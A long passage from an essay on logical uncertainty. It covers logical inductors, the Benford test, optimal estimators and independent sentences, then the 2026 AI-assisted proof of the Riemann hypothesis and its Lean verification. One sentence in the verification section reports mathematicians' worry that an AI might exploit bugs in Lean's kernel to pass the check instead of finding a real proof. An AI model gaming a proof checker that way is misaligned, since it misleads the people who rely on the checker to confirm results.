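Unlike the traders, the agent does not have to be fast, and its computation is enormous. To check one list of candidate prices for 100 sentences, it may have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as underspecified, since it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the candidate prices.

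### Where the prices end up

The price Pₙ(φ) of every sentence φ converges to a limit P∞(φ). If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The trader has to limit its holdings, because one that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would profit on each round but have no limit on its possible losses, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

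The limiting prices are also coherent:

- P∞(φ) = 1 if the axioms prove φ.
- P∞(φ) = 0 if the axioms refute φ.
- P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ) if the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true.

If a proved sentence stayed at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 5 cents each time. If two mutually exclusive sentences φ and ψ settled at 30 and 40 cents and "φ or ψ" settled at 60, a trader could buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents and sell one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps the 10-cent difference.

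The third result, non-dogmatism, is that P∞(φ) > 0 unless the axioms refute φ, and P∞(φ) < 1 unless they prove it. Suppose the axioms do not refute φ but its price falls towards zero. A trader with a dollar can buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but the number of shares it holds grows without bound. There is always a plausible world in which φ is true and each share is worth a dollar, so the trader's possible winnings have no limit.

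A logical inductor that ran forever would therefore become certain of every decidable sentence, as the removal claim requires, but never of an independent one. The proved limits constrain the probability it assigns to an independent sentence only loosely. That probability cannot fall below a constant times 2^(−K), where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence.

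### Confidence that runs ahead of proof

An agent could become certain of every theorem in a much cruder way, by giving each sentence a probability of 0 until its proof arrives and 1 afterwards. A logical inductor does better when the theorems follow a pattern. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time algorithm can write down, however hard they are to prove. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

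A logical inductor can learn to trust a pattern of provable sentences well before each one is proved, which Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists, and its running time doubles each time the input goes up by one. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Running the program on input n proves φₙ, but the deductive process may not do so until around day 2ⁿ. For large enough n, a logical inductor is nearly certain of φₙ by day n. If its price for φₙ kept falling below 90 cents on day n, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 for a profit of at least 10 cents, and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

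This complicates the claim that computational hardness causes logical uncertainty. Proving φ₁₀₀ may take vastly more computation than the agent has done, yet the agent can be almost sure of it. A hard proof leaves an agent uncertain only if there is also no pattern that a fast trader could use to predict the answer. Someone who accepts the claim can reply that recognising a pattern settles the question with less computation. That is reasonable for practical purposes, although a pattern, unlike a proof, sometimes fails.

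Logical inductors learn relationships between sentences in the same way. If a fast algorithm lists groups of seven sentences, and the axioms prove that exactly three in each group are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about 3, even if the agent has no idea which three are true. If the total kept exceeding 3.1, a trader could sell one share of each sentence, pay out $3 and keep the rest.

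The agent also cannot foresee any drift in its prices. The price of φₙ on day n approaches the agent's estimate of what that price will be on a stated later day. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that this alone does not mean the agent trusts its later beliefs. An agent at 50% could expect to become certain of φ exactly when φ is false, and its expected later price would still be 50%. They therefore state a stronger theorem. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it already gives φ at least 95% on that supposition.

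### Ten per cent for the Ackermann digits of pi

On day n a trader has enough time to compute the n-th digit of pi. Day-n prices for "the n-th digit is a 7" therefore approach 0 or 1, whichever is correct, rather than settling at 10%. To make the digits too hard for traders to compute in time, Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ack(n, n)-th digit instead, where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual version, Ack(n, n) is 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3. For n = 4 it is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3.

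Let φₙ be the sentence "the digit of pi in position Ack(n, n) after the decimal point is a 7". The first three sentences are false, because the digits are 1, 6 and 5. Nobody is ever likely to know whether the fourth is true. Yet all the sentences are decidable, and a fast algorithm can write them down.

A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if no fast rule can pick out a selection in which the share of true sentences differs from p in the long run. The rule gives each sentence a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, and the weights must have an infinite sum so that the rule cannot select just a few cases. If tₙ is 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, the condition is

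(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p

for every such rule. The rule may take the market's prices into account. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, then Pₙ(φₙ) → p.

In the example, p is 0.1. Suppose the price kept dropping below 8 cents. A trader could buy a share each time, waiting for one digit to be settled before buying the next. If a tenth of its shares paid a dollar, it would gain at least 2 cents a share on average, and its winnings would grow without limit. If fewer than a tenth paid out in the long run, the trader's buying rule would have selected digits with unusually few 7s, which contradicts the assumption.

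Nobody has proved that assumption. It is stronger than ordinary unpredictability because the rule can read prices from a computation much too slow for the rule to carry out.

If the assumption holds, this is good support for the number claim. Every logical inductor must arrive at 10% for these sentences, whatever probabilities it assigns to others, because an agent that stayed at 60% would lose money to a trader that only sold.

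### No deadline for any one sentence

The theorem does not give a day by which the price must be close to 10%. A trader that buys a share of φ₄ on day 4 may have to wait something like Ack(4, 4) days to collect. Its mistaken opponent loses at most a few cents in that time.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. The agent could set every price to zero on day 23, or give each of the first billion Ackermann sentences a probability of 60% on its day, and still meet the criterion. The single-question objection therefore applies here too, because the criterion requires a probability of 10% only from some point in the sequence onwards, and any particular sentence may come before that point.

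No program can compute, for any theorem φ and any margin, a deadline after which the price of φ stays within that margin of a dollar. If one could, we could decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a missed deadline, meaning a later day when the price is outside the margin. A provable sentence has a proof and never misses a deadline. If a sentence is unprovable, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below a dollar, so it eventually misses one. But no program can decide which sentences are provable in a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic.

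The 2017 paper lists further drawbacks. The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to select which sentences to work on. Someone who cared only about Goldbach's conjecture could not direct it to focus on related sentences.

### When the right probabilities look badly calibrated

The Ackermann digits also complicate calibration. For example, a sequence of sentences can be arranged in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in the k-th cluster are all true if the digit of pi in position Ack(k, k) is even and all false if it is odd. An agent that cannot predict these digits should give every late sentence a probability of 50%.

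The agent's record will look terrible. Each cluster makes up about 90% of all the sentences up to its end. The tenth contains a billion sentences, while the first nine contain about 111 million in total. If the tenth digit is even, at least 90% of the sentences through the tenth cluster are true. If the eleventh digit is then odd, the next ten billion sentences are false, and the share of true sentences falls to 10% or less. The share keeps swinging like this forever and is near 50% only while moving between the extremes.

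The Brier score is a fairer measure here. An agent that always says 50% scores 0.25 at every stage. An agent that always said 90% would score 0.09 or better at the end of the tenth cluster in this example and about 0.73 or worse at the end of the eleventh, because it was lucky about one digit and then unlucky about another.

For this reason Garrabrant and colleagues prove only a limited form of calibration, which they call recurring calibration. Suppose that on infinitely many days the agent's price for that day's sentence lies between a and b. If the share of true sentences on those days converges, its limit lies between a and b. If it does not converge, it still returns to that range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often.

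A trader can exploit an agent that lacks this property by betting in batches. Suppose that, among the sentences priced at about 80 cents, the running proportion of true ones eventually stays below 75%. The trader sells a tiny fraction of a share on each day with that price, so that the whole batch adds up to one share. It makes the batch much longer than everything before it, so the earlier sentences hardly affect the proportion, and at most about 75% of the batch can be true. The trader therefore takes in about 80 cents and pays out at most about 75. It waits for the whole batch to be settled before starting another. This plan fails against the clusters, because a long batch is as likely to end in a true cluster as in a false one.

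The guarantee is stronger if a fast algorithm can find out how each forecast turned out before the agent has to make the next. The gap between the average price and the share of true sentences then converges to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar change for the clusters, weakening the definition of pseudorandomness to cover only selections spread thinly enough for earlier answers to arrive before later forecasts. If the digits are unpredictable, the clusters meet this weaker definition, which restores the result that their prices approach 50%.

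Calibration is also easy to fake. An agent whose 80% forecasts come true only 70% of the time can improve its calibration by assigning 80% to some sentences it is sure are true.

### Two forerunners and a successor

Before the market criterion, the same research group tried to achieve the statistical guesses and the logical consistency separately. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) worked on the guesses in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*. Their test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that begins with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below, and nobody is likely ever to learn its first digit. Powers of 3 provably follow Benford's law, so about 30.1% of such numbers should begin with a 1. An algorithm passes the test if its probability for "the n-th number begins with a 1" tends to log₁₀ 2,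 or about 0.301.

Hard-coding the answer would be cheating, so the paper gives an algorithm that passes every test of this kind. The algorithm considers the simple groups that contain the sentence, meaning those that a short program can recognise. It looks for a probability that meets a condition for every such group Y. There must be another simple group X containing the sentence such that, among the settled sentences in both X and Y, the share of true ones is close to that probability. This is a mechanical approach to the reference-class problem, and unlike the later market, it has a limit on its running time. The paper leaves open whether any algorithm within that limit could pass the tests and also be coherent in the long run.

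The consistency came a year later. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, start from the complaint that coherence in the limit asks too little, since an agent could give a theorem any probability at all until the day of its proof. They add three conditions on the earlier probabilities:

1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If each sentence in an easily listed sequence implies the next, the probability of the n-th sentence on day n converges.
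3. If exactly one sentence in each of an easily listed series of triples is true, the three probabilities come to add up to 1.

The third condition extends to groups of any fixed size, so the probabilities of the ten possible values of an Ackermann digit must come to add up to 1. None of the conditions involves frequencies, so they don't require each value to get 10%. Logical inductors satisfy all three conditions and also give each value 10%, but the 10% result depends on the running-time limit.

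Later work extends the idea from beliefs to decisions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer describe an agent that faces an endless series of choices, such as bets on digits of pi or games against other agents. Each of many competing hypotheses recommends choices and predicts their rewards. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations earn the predicted rewards. It learns to value a pseudorandom lottery at its average payout, so it would eventually pay about ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if an Ackermann digit is 7.

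### Comparison with optimal estimators

Logical induction and Kosoy's average-case theory both define good probabilities by what fast rivals cannot improve on, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Logical induction | Optimal estimators |
|---|---|---|
| What receives a probability | Every sentence of a formal language, with new prices each day | Questions drawn from a stated distribution |
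| Rivals | Traders that see the prices and run in time polynomial in the day number | Forecasters that run in time polynomial in the question's size |
| The agent's own resources | Any finite amount of computation each day | Polynomial time, sometimes with advice |
| Guarantee | No rival can win without limit while risking a limited amount | No rival has a Brier score that is better by more than a negligible amount |
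| Where the agent may still be badly wrong | On any finite number of days | On a small share of questions of each size, and on any finite number of sizes |
| Existence | Always, by an explicit algorithm | Always with advice, under a weaker standard; without it, only for some problems |
| Independent sentences | Prices settle strictly between 0 and 1 | No outcome to score, so no probability |

The choice between a sequence and a distribution matters for the simplest bet on pi, whether the 2ᵏ-th digit is odd. With only one such question of each size and no advice, Kosoy's definition rules out the natural forecast of 50%. In a market, a trader's gains and losses add up over all the days, so one that always buys "odd" at 50 cents a share breaks even in the long run if half the digits are odd. Given that the digits are pseudorandom, a logical inductor's price therefore tends to 50 cents, without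 needing a distribution over positions.

Kosoy's theory is closer to something an engineer could use. When a fast algorithm can generate questions with their answers, an agent can measure its Brier score on questions of the size it cares about and produce each forecast in polynomial time. A logical inductor offers no such check, and it needs far more computation to set its prices than any of the traders it has to withstand. The number claim is about what an agent's own computation can detect, and Kosoy's definition fits this better because it puts the same kind of time limit on the agent and its rivals.

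## Mathematical uncertainty that more computation would not remove

There are mathematical questions for which an agent will never find an answer or a proof, however long it computes. If uncertainty about mathematics has causes other than limited computation, these questions are the first place to look for them.

### From a digit of pi to the continuum hypothesis

An ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory can take any finite number of steps, but it cannot finish an infinite search. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that avoids this limit by reporting whether any given ordinary program will ever stop. Mathematicians can also adopt new axioms that let them prove sentences the old axioms left open.

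| Question | Any finite amount of computation | A halting oracle | New axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the googolth digit of pi odd? | Settles it | Settles it | Not needed |
| Is it true that no odd number is perfect? | Settles it if an odd perfect number exists; otherwise only if there is a proof | Settles it | Needed only if the usual axioms give no proof |
| Does a given program ever stop? | Settles it if the program stops; otherwise only if there is a proof | Settles it | Settle further cases, but never all of them |
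| Is the continuum hypothesis true? | Never settles it | Confirms only that ZFC leaves it open | Settle it, in a direction that depends on the axiom |

If no odd perfect number exists, an agent can't confirm this by searching, however long the search runs. It would need a proof, or a halting oracle to determine that the search never stops. A search could find an odd perfect number if there is one, but Pascal Ochem and Michaël Rao proved in 2012 that such a number would have more than 1,500 digits, so a direct search is unlikely to reach it.

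If Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute "no odd number is perfect", then the sentence is true. If some odd number N were perfect, Peano arithmetic could refute the sentence by listing N's divisors and adding them up. An agent that somehow learned that the sentence was independent would therefore be certain it was true.

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it stops. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on itself and then does the opposite of what the first predicts. There are also individual programs whose behavior the usual axioms, ZFC, cannot prove. For example, one program lists the theorems of ZFC and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program never stops, but by a theorem of Gödel's, ZFC cannot prove that it never stops. Stronger axioms can prove it, but the same problem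 then arises for a program that searches their theorems for a contradiction.

Even a halting oracle leaves some questions about whole numbers open. For any given n, it can determine whether a search for primes x and x + 2 above n will ever stop. Whether there are infinitely many such pairs depends on every n, so settling it this way takes a second oracle, which determines whether programs that use the first will halt. Further oracles can be added in the same way, and the number needed is finite for each sentence of arithmetic but has no upper bound across all of them.

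Unprovable truths are common in one sense. *Average-Case Hardness of Proving Tautologies and Theorems* (Monroe, 2022) uses sentences stating that a string x is random, meaning that no program shorter than half of x's length prints it. Gregory Chaitin showed that a sound set of axioms cannot prove such a sentence once x is long enough. But nearly all strings are random, because there are too few short programs to print them. Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen concluded that true but unprovable sentences make up at least a fixed share of all sentences of a given length. That share may be minute. If the fixed wording of the sentence takes 1,000 bits, the guaranteed share is only about one sentence in 10³⁰¹.

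These sentences also show that an unprovable sentence need not be uncertain. Fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁰ of all 1,000-bit strings has a program shorter than 500 bits, so an agent that tosses a coin 1,000 times can be practically certain that the resulting string has no such program, although it may have no way to prove it.

Kosoy's example of an independent sentence is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute the hypothesis, as Gödel showed in 1938, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. This independence doesn't imply that the hypothesis is true, because no finite calculation would expose a counterexample if it were false. Set theorists have found axioms that settle it in opposite directions. Gödel's axiom of constructibility, that every set appears at some stage of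 a definite building process, implies the hypothesis, while Martin's maximum implies that exactly one size lies in between.

Whether an agent can be uncertain about the continuum hypothesis depends on what set theory describes. Gödel, a realist, held that there is one universe of sets, in which the hypothesis is either true or false. On that view, more computation would not be enough to remove the agent's uncertainty, since it could know every output of any computer or halting oracle and still not know the answer. It would need a reason to accept one axiom over another. Gödel thought that an axiom's consequences could supply a reason, much as successful predictions support a theory in physics. The agent would need computation to work out those consequences, but would have to judge separately how strongly they support the axiom.

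Pluralists such as Joel David Hamkins hold that there are many universes of sets, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. For a pluralist, an agent that knows which axioms imply the hypothesis and which imply its negation has nothing left to be unsure about. The claim that enough computation would remove the agent's uncertainty then still holds, because what follows from given axioms depends on what can be proved from them, and a halting oracle can determine whether a search for a proof will succeed. Most pluralists still accept that there is a fact about whether a given program stops. Hamkins doubts even that, since his universes may differ in their whole numbers.

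The number claim is of little use here on either view. A logical inductor's probability for the hypothesis would converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, but no frequency or calculation identifies that value.

### What belief in the Riemann hypothesis rested on

Few mathematicians spend their days on independent sentences. A better test of the cause claim is an ordinary hard conjecture that people believed for a long time before anyone proved it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function

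ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

extended to the complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros lie on one line, where the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a smooth estimate.

Like the sentence about odd perfect numbers, the Riemann hypothesis could be refuted by a search but never confirmed by one. A commenter on the prediction-market page *Is the Riemann hypothesis true, false or unprovable in ZFC?* describes such a search. A program can divide the strip that contains the zeros into small squares and calculate how many zeros each square holds. As the squares shrink and the search extends further along the strip, any zero off the line eventually turns up in a square that doesn't touch the line.

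Mathematicians had long expected the search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis to fail. *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) described them as "quietly confident" of the hypothesis and extremely confident of Goldbach's conjecture. In late 2024, the 63 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* gave it a combined probability of 92%, assuming someone settled the question by 2100.

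Part of the confidence in the Riemann hypothesis came from calculation. *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis* calls the numerical evidence perhaps the most important concrete reason for belief, though it warns against relying on such evidence in this field. By 2021, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked about the first 12 trillion zeros above the real axis and found all of them on the critical line.

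A closely related conjecture justifies the warning. The Möbius function is 0 for numbers divisible by a square larger than 1. For other numbers, it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd, as in ARC's example. *Thoughts on the Riemann hypothesis* notes that its signs behave roughly like tosses of a fair coin. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that the sum of the first n values is smaller than √n in absolute value for every n greater than 1, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture held in every case computed, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

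The other support came from an analogy with certain polynomials built from random matrices. Their zeros are spaced much like those of ζ, and the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis has been proved for them. *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) infers that a fact about ζ cannot count against the hypothesis if the same fact holds for the polynomials. The analogy answers doubts well but is weaker as a reason for belief, because the counterpart holds for a simple reason that had no known equivalent for ζ.

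Gowers suggests that such judgements are about whether an undiscovered reason exists. By his "no-miracle principle", a surprising and natural mathematical statement is true only if it is true for a reason. Each zero found on the line makes it harder to believe that the pattern has no reason. But a pattern can have a reason and still break. The number e raised to the power π√163 begins 262537412640768743.999999999999, so it looks like a whole number. It isn't, and advanced number theory explains why it comes so close.

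A different kind of computation eventually led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude and released on 20 November 2026 by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company. On Shannon's measure, learning that the hypothesis was true carried only about an eighth of a bit for anyone who already thought it 92% likely. Forecasters evidently judged the truth of the hypothesis quite well but badly misjudged how soon anyone would prove it. On Metaculus, 21 forecasters had predicted a solution in December 2059, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a remark that forecasters still expected one in 2035 a week before the proof.

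### A missing idea

A person who lacks the right idea can remain unsure about a mathematical question after doing much more computation than someone who has it. For example, removing two opposite corners from a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them exactly, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? A person who tries one arrangement after another may be unsure for hours. Another person notices that the two missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no.

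The reply that this is lack of computation after all has a theorem behind it. In 1973 Levin described a universal search for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives a program of length l bits a share of about 2⁻ˡ of the time, and checks whatever the programs print. If some l-bit program finds a solution in t steps, the universal search finds one in about

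2ˡ × t

steps, plus the time for checking. Proofs are easy to check, so with this method an agent can find a proof of any theorem without having a single idea of its own.

The factor 2ˡ comes from not knowing the method. If a 1,000-bit program could print a certain proof in a million steps, the universal search would need about 10³⁰⁷ steps. Going through possible proofs one by one usually takes even longer. A 5,000-character proof in a 50-symbol alphabet is one of about 10⁸⁴⁹⁵ strings of that length. A hint that fixes 100 bits of the program makes the universal search about 10³⁰ times shorter.

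An idea and an amount of computation are therefore interchangeable in principle, and the cause claim is literally true of the person with the dominoes. But replacing an idea can take so much computation that the claim often leads to the wrong practical advice. Doubling that person's time would probably achieve nothing, while one sentence about colours would settle the matter. As far as anyone knows, the reverse is true for a remote digit of pi, because the agent has a method and lacks only the time to run it. Complexity theorists ignore the factor 2ˡ because it stays constant as inputs grow, but it can account for almost all the computation needed for a single question, so the single-question objection applies here too.

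Checking more zeros could never have produced certainty about the Riemann hypothesis. The successful computation was a search for an argument. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a very early analysis suggested the proof uses the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to other fields. Some months earlier, Scientific American had reported that neither humans nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis. In October, an OpenAI model proved a weaker form, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Tao called this the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that humans and AI together might prove the full hypothesis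 by 2050.

Someone who holds that computational hardness causes logical uncertainty can fairly point out that the missing idea came from a machine, which did nothing except compute. But the case doesn't support describing the agent as having a known procedure and too little time to run it.

### Doubt about one's own steps

David Hume argued in 1739 that the rules of mathematics are certain but the people who apply them make mistakes, so all mathematical knowledge is only probable. An agent that has finished a proof can still be unsure whether it made a mistake. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that all of them are right is about 90%.

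An agent may doubt an answer even after doing the computation that settles the question, because it could have made a mistake. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that computational hardness causes logical uncertainty. But checking the answer is more computation, and it reduces the doubt if mistakes are independent. For example, a second pass that catches nine errors in ten raises the agent's confidence from about 90% to about 99%. Mistakes are not always independent, though. A mathematician with a mistaken belief about prime numbers will make the same mistake on every pass, and a faulty chip may give the same wrong answer each time. Whether a particular brain or chip is faulty is a fact about the physical world, so this part of the doubt is empirical.

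The Riemann proof was far too long for a person to check. Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, and it ran to 17 million lines. A careful reader with a one-in-a-million chance of misjudging each line would have about a 4 in 100 million chance of getting through the whole proof without a mistake. The AI also wrote a version in ordinary language, but it came to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge found it unreadable.

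Lean relies on a small program, its kernel, that accepts or rejects each step, so doubt about millions of steps becomes doubt about one program. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and that people found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Some mathematicians worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked.

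For this reason, several people ran checkers that different programmers had written in different languages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes one such check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, Lean's kernel accepted them all, and an independent kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. If six checkers each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a false proof, the chance of all six accepting it would be 10⁻¹⁸. Real checkers are not fully independent, because they all implement the same logic.

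Breitner therefore wrote a checker called con-leche, with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That proof assumes set theory. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a logic like Lean's can be translated into ZFC with additional axioms, which assert that certain very large infinite sets exist. By Gödel's theorem, the consistency of these axioms cannot be proved from the axioms themselves.

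So some doubt remains about whether the axioms are consistent, and the claim that they are has the same form as the sentence about odd perfect numbers. A search through the consequences of the axioms would find a contradiction if there is one, but could never confirm that there is none. Consistency is also all that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs for its conclusion to be true. If the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation would refute it, Lean's logic could reproduce that calculation, and the logic would then prove both the hypothesis and its negation. Someone who thinks enormous infinite sets are a fiction can therefore accept the result, provided the fiction contains no contradiction.

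### Doubt about what a sentence says

Philosophers have also tried to explain mathematical ignorance without mentioning computation. In his 1984 book *Inquiry*, Robert Stalnaker treats the content of a belief as the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so they all have the same content, which rules nothing out and which nobody can fail to believe. On Stalnaker's view, a person who seems unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd is really unsure about language. They don't know whether the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd" expresses that necessary truth or a necessary falsehood. Other philosophers call this the metalinguistic view.

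Hartry Field and other critics object that the metalinguistic view leaves the same ignorance unexplained. The person may know exactly what "digit", "pi" and "odd" mean and how English combines them. These facts determine whether the sentence is true, so if the person is still unsure, they must have failed to work out what the facts imply. Critics also point out that an English and a French mathematician who prove the same theorem seem to learn the same thing, though on the metalinguistic view each learns something about a different sentence.

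Stalnaker answers that a person can hold beliefs in separate compartments. Someone might know all the relevant facts about language but not combine them until they do a calculation. This answer largely supports the claim that computational hardness causes logical uncertainty, since combining the facts takes computation.

People are sometimes unsure what a mathematical sentence means, and proof-checking software has made this more common. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short piece of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's last theorem. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the code covers the case 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which makes the statement false. An agent certain of Fermat's last theorem should be equally certain that this statement is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't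 state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Long definitions make such doubts hard to remove. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that an AI system proved the statement, which it probably could not have done if they were badly wrong.

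Unlimited computation could derive every provable consequence of a formal definition, and a strange consequence might expose an error, but we would still have to read or ask the people who use the word to learn what they meant by it. That is ordinary empirical uncertainty, so it limits the scope of the claim that computational hardness causes logical uncertainty but does not refute it. For the Riemann hypothesis, there was little doubt that the formal statement matched the intended one. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had carefully vetted it. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

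### Remembered and borrowed answers

Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis today have not checked any of the proof. On 22 November, Häggström (2026) answered the title question of *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* with "Probably", because experts had verified the Lean proof. News from other people can thus remove most of an agent's logical uncertainty with almost no computation, just as the observer of the computer with one output wire can read the wire.

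The answer still came from computation, which somebody else did, but the reader's remaining doubt is now about whether the checkers were honest and competent. Proving theorems wouldn't resolve that doubt, but a reader can look for independent reports. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that dozens of people had compiled the library and had all obtained the same raw proof.

Forgetting causes a similar problem for the exact wording of the cause claim. Suppose an agent factors 7614829 on Monday and has forgotten the result by Tuesday. It is again unsure whether the number is prime, although it has already done enough computation to settle the question. The claim has to be about results that the agent can still use. That wording also covers the opposite case, a person who remembers reading that a certain 300-digit number is prime but has never tested it.

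An agent can also accept an answer from someone else's computation without learning why it is true. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the first. A reader with the same one-in-a-million error rate per line would have a 93% chance of reading it without a misjudgement. But Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written in more traditional mathematical language, still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. In Gowers's terms, mathematicians now know that there is a reason for the pattern in the zeros, but many have yet to learn what it is.

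### Hardness as a sign of noncomputability

If computational hardness is the source of logical uncertainty, then ordinary mathematical doubt comes from limited computation, and unprovable sentences are an edge case. Monroe proposes the reverse, that some problems are hard for limited agents because related problems are impossible even for agents with unlimited computation.

A sentence stating that a long string x is random has no proof of any length, so it has none of at most t characters. A finite search through all the proofs up to that length would confirm this, but the time it takes grows exponentially with t. Monroe conjectures that any algorithm that recognises every sentence without a short proof, and never makes a mistake, would need more than polynomial time on a substantial share of true unprovable sentences. On a stronger version of the conjecture, it would have to use brute force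 on them.

A programmer could add a rule that answers "no" at once to sentences of this form. To account for this, Monroe includes sentences based on every universal programming language, and no program can recognise all of them. The same questions can also appear as tautologies, formulas that are true whatever values their variables take. If the conjecture holds, no method gives short proofs of all tautologies, and recognising tautologies is hard on average for any distribution that gives enough weight to these cases.

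Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that adding an independent sentence as an axiom can shorten the proofs of some existing theorems by an arbitrary amount. A new axiom can therefore, like a new idea, reduce the computation needed to settle a decidable sentence. Monroe conjectures that new axioms also speed up proofs of tautologies.

Nobody has proved any of these conjectures, and the main one would imply that P differs from NP. Even if the main conjecture is true, a finite search can settle each question about short proofs, so an agent's doubt about such a question would still come from limited computation. Monroe's proposal would explain why that search takes so much computation. Monroe leaves open whether the proposal extends to one-way functions, on which the pseudorandomness results depend.

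The conjecture concerns algorithms that must never be wrong, so it is a poor guide to how uncertain an agent should be. A forecaster that recognises a sentence about a long random string can immediately assign 100% probability to the sentence having no short proof, and be right every time.

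## How well language models' confidence matches their answers in mathematics and code

Language models have limited computing budgets, and researchers can compare their confidence with their results on thousands of mathematical questions. Most studies that do this record the model's confidence that its own answer is right, which is not always a probability for a mathematical sentence. For a yes-or-no question the two are equivalent, so a model that answers "composite" about the number plate with 90% confidence has given "prime" a probability of 10%. A model asked for the plate's smallest prime factor that answers "271" with 90% confidence leaves the other 10% unassigned. When the task is to write a program or prove a conjecture, the model is forecasting its own success, so it could be 99% sure that a conjecture is true but only 5% sure that it can prove it.

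### Where the confidence comes from

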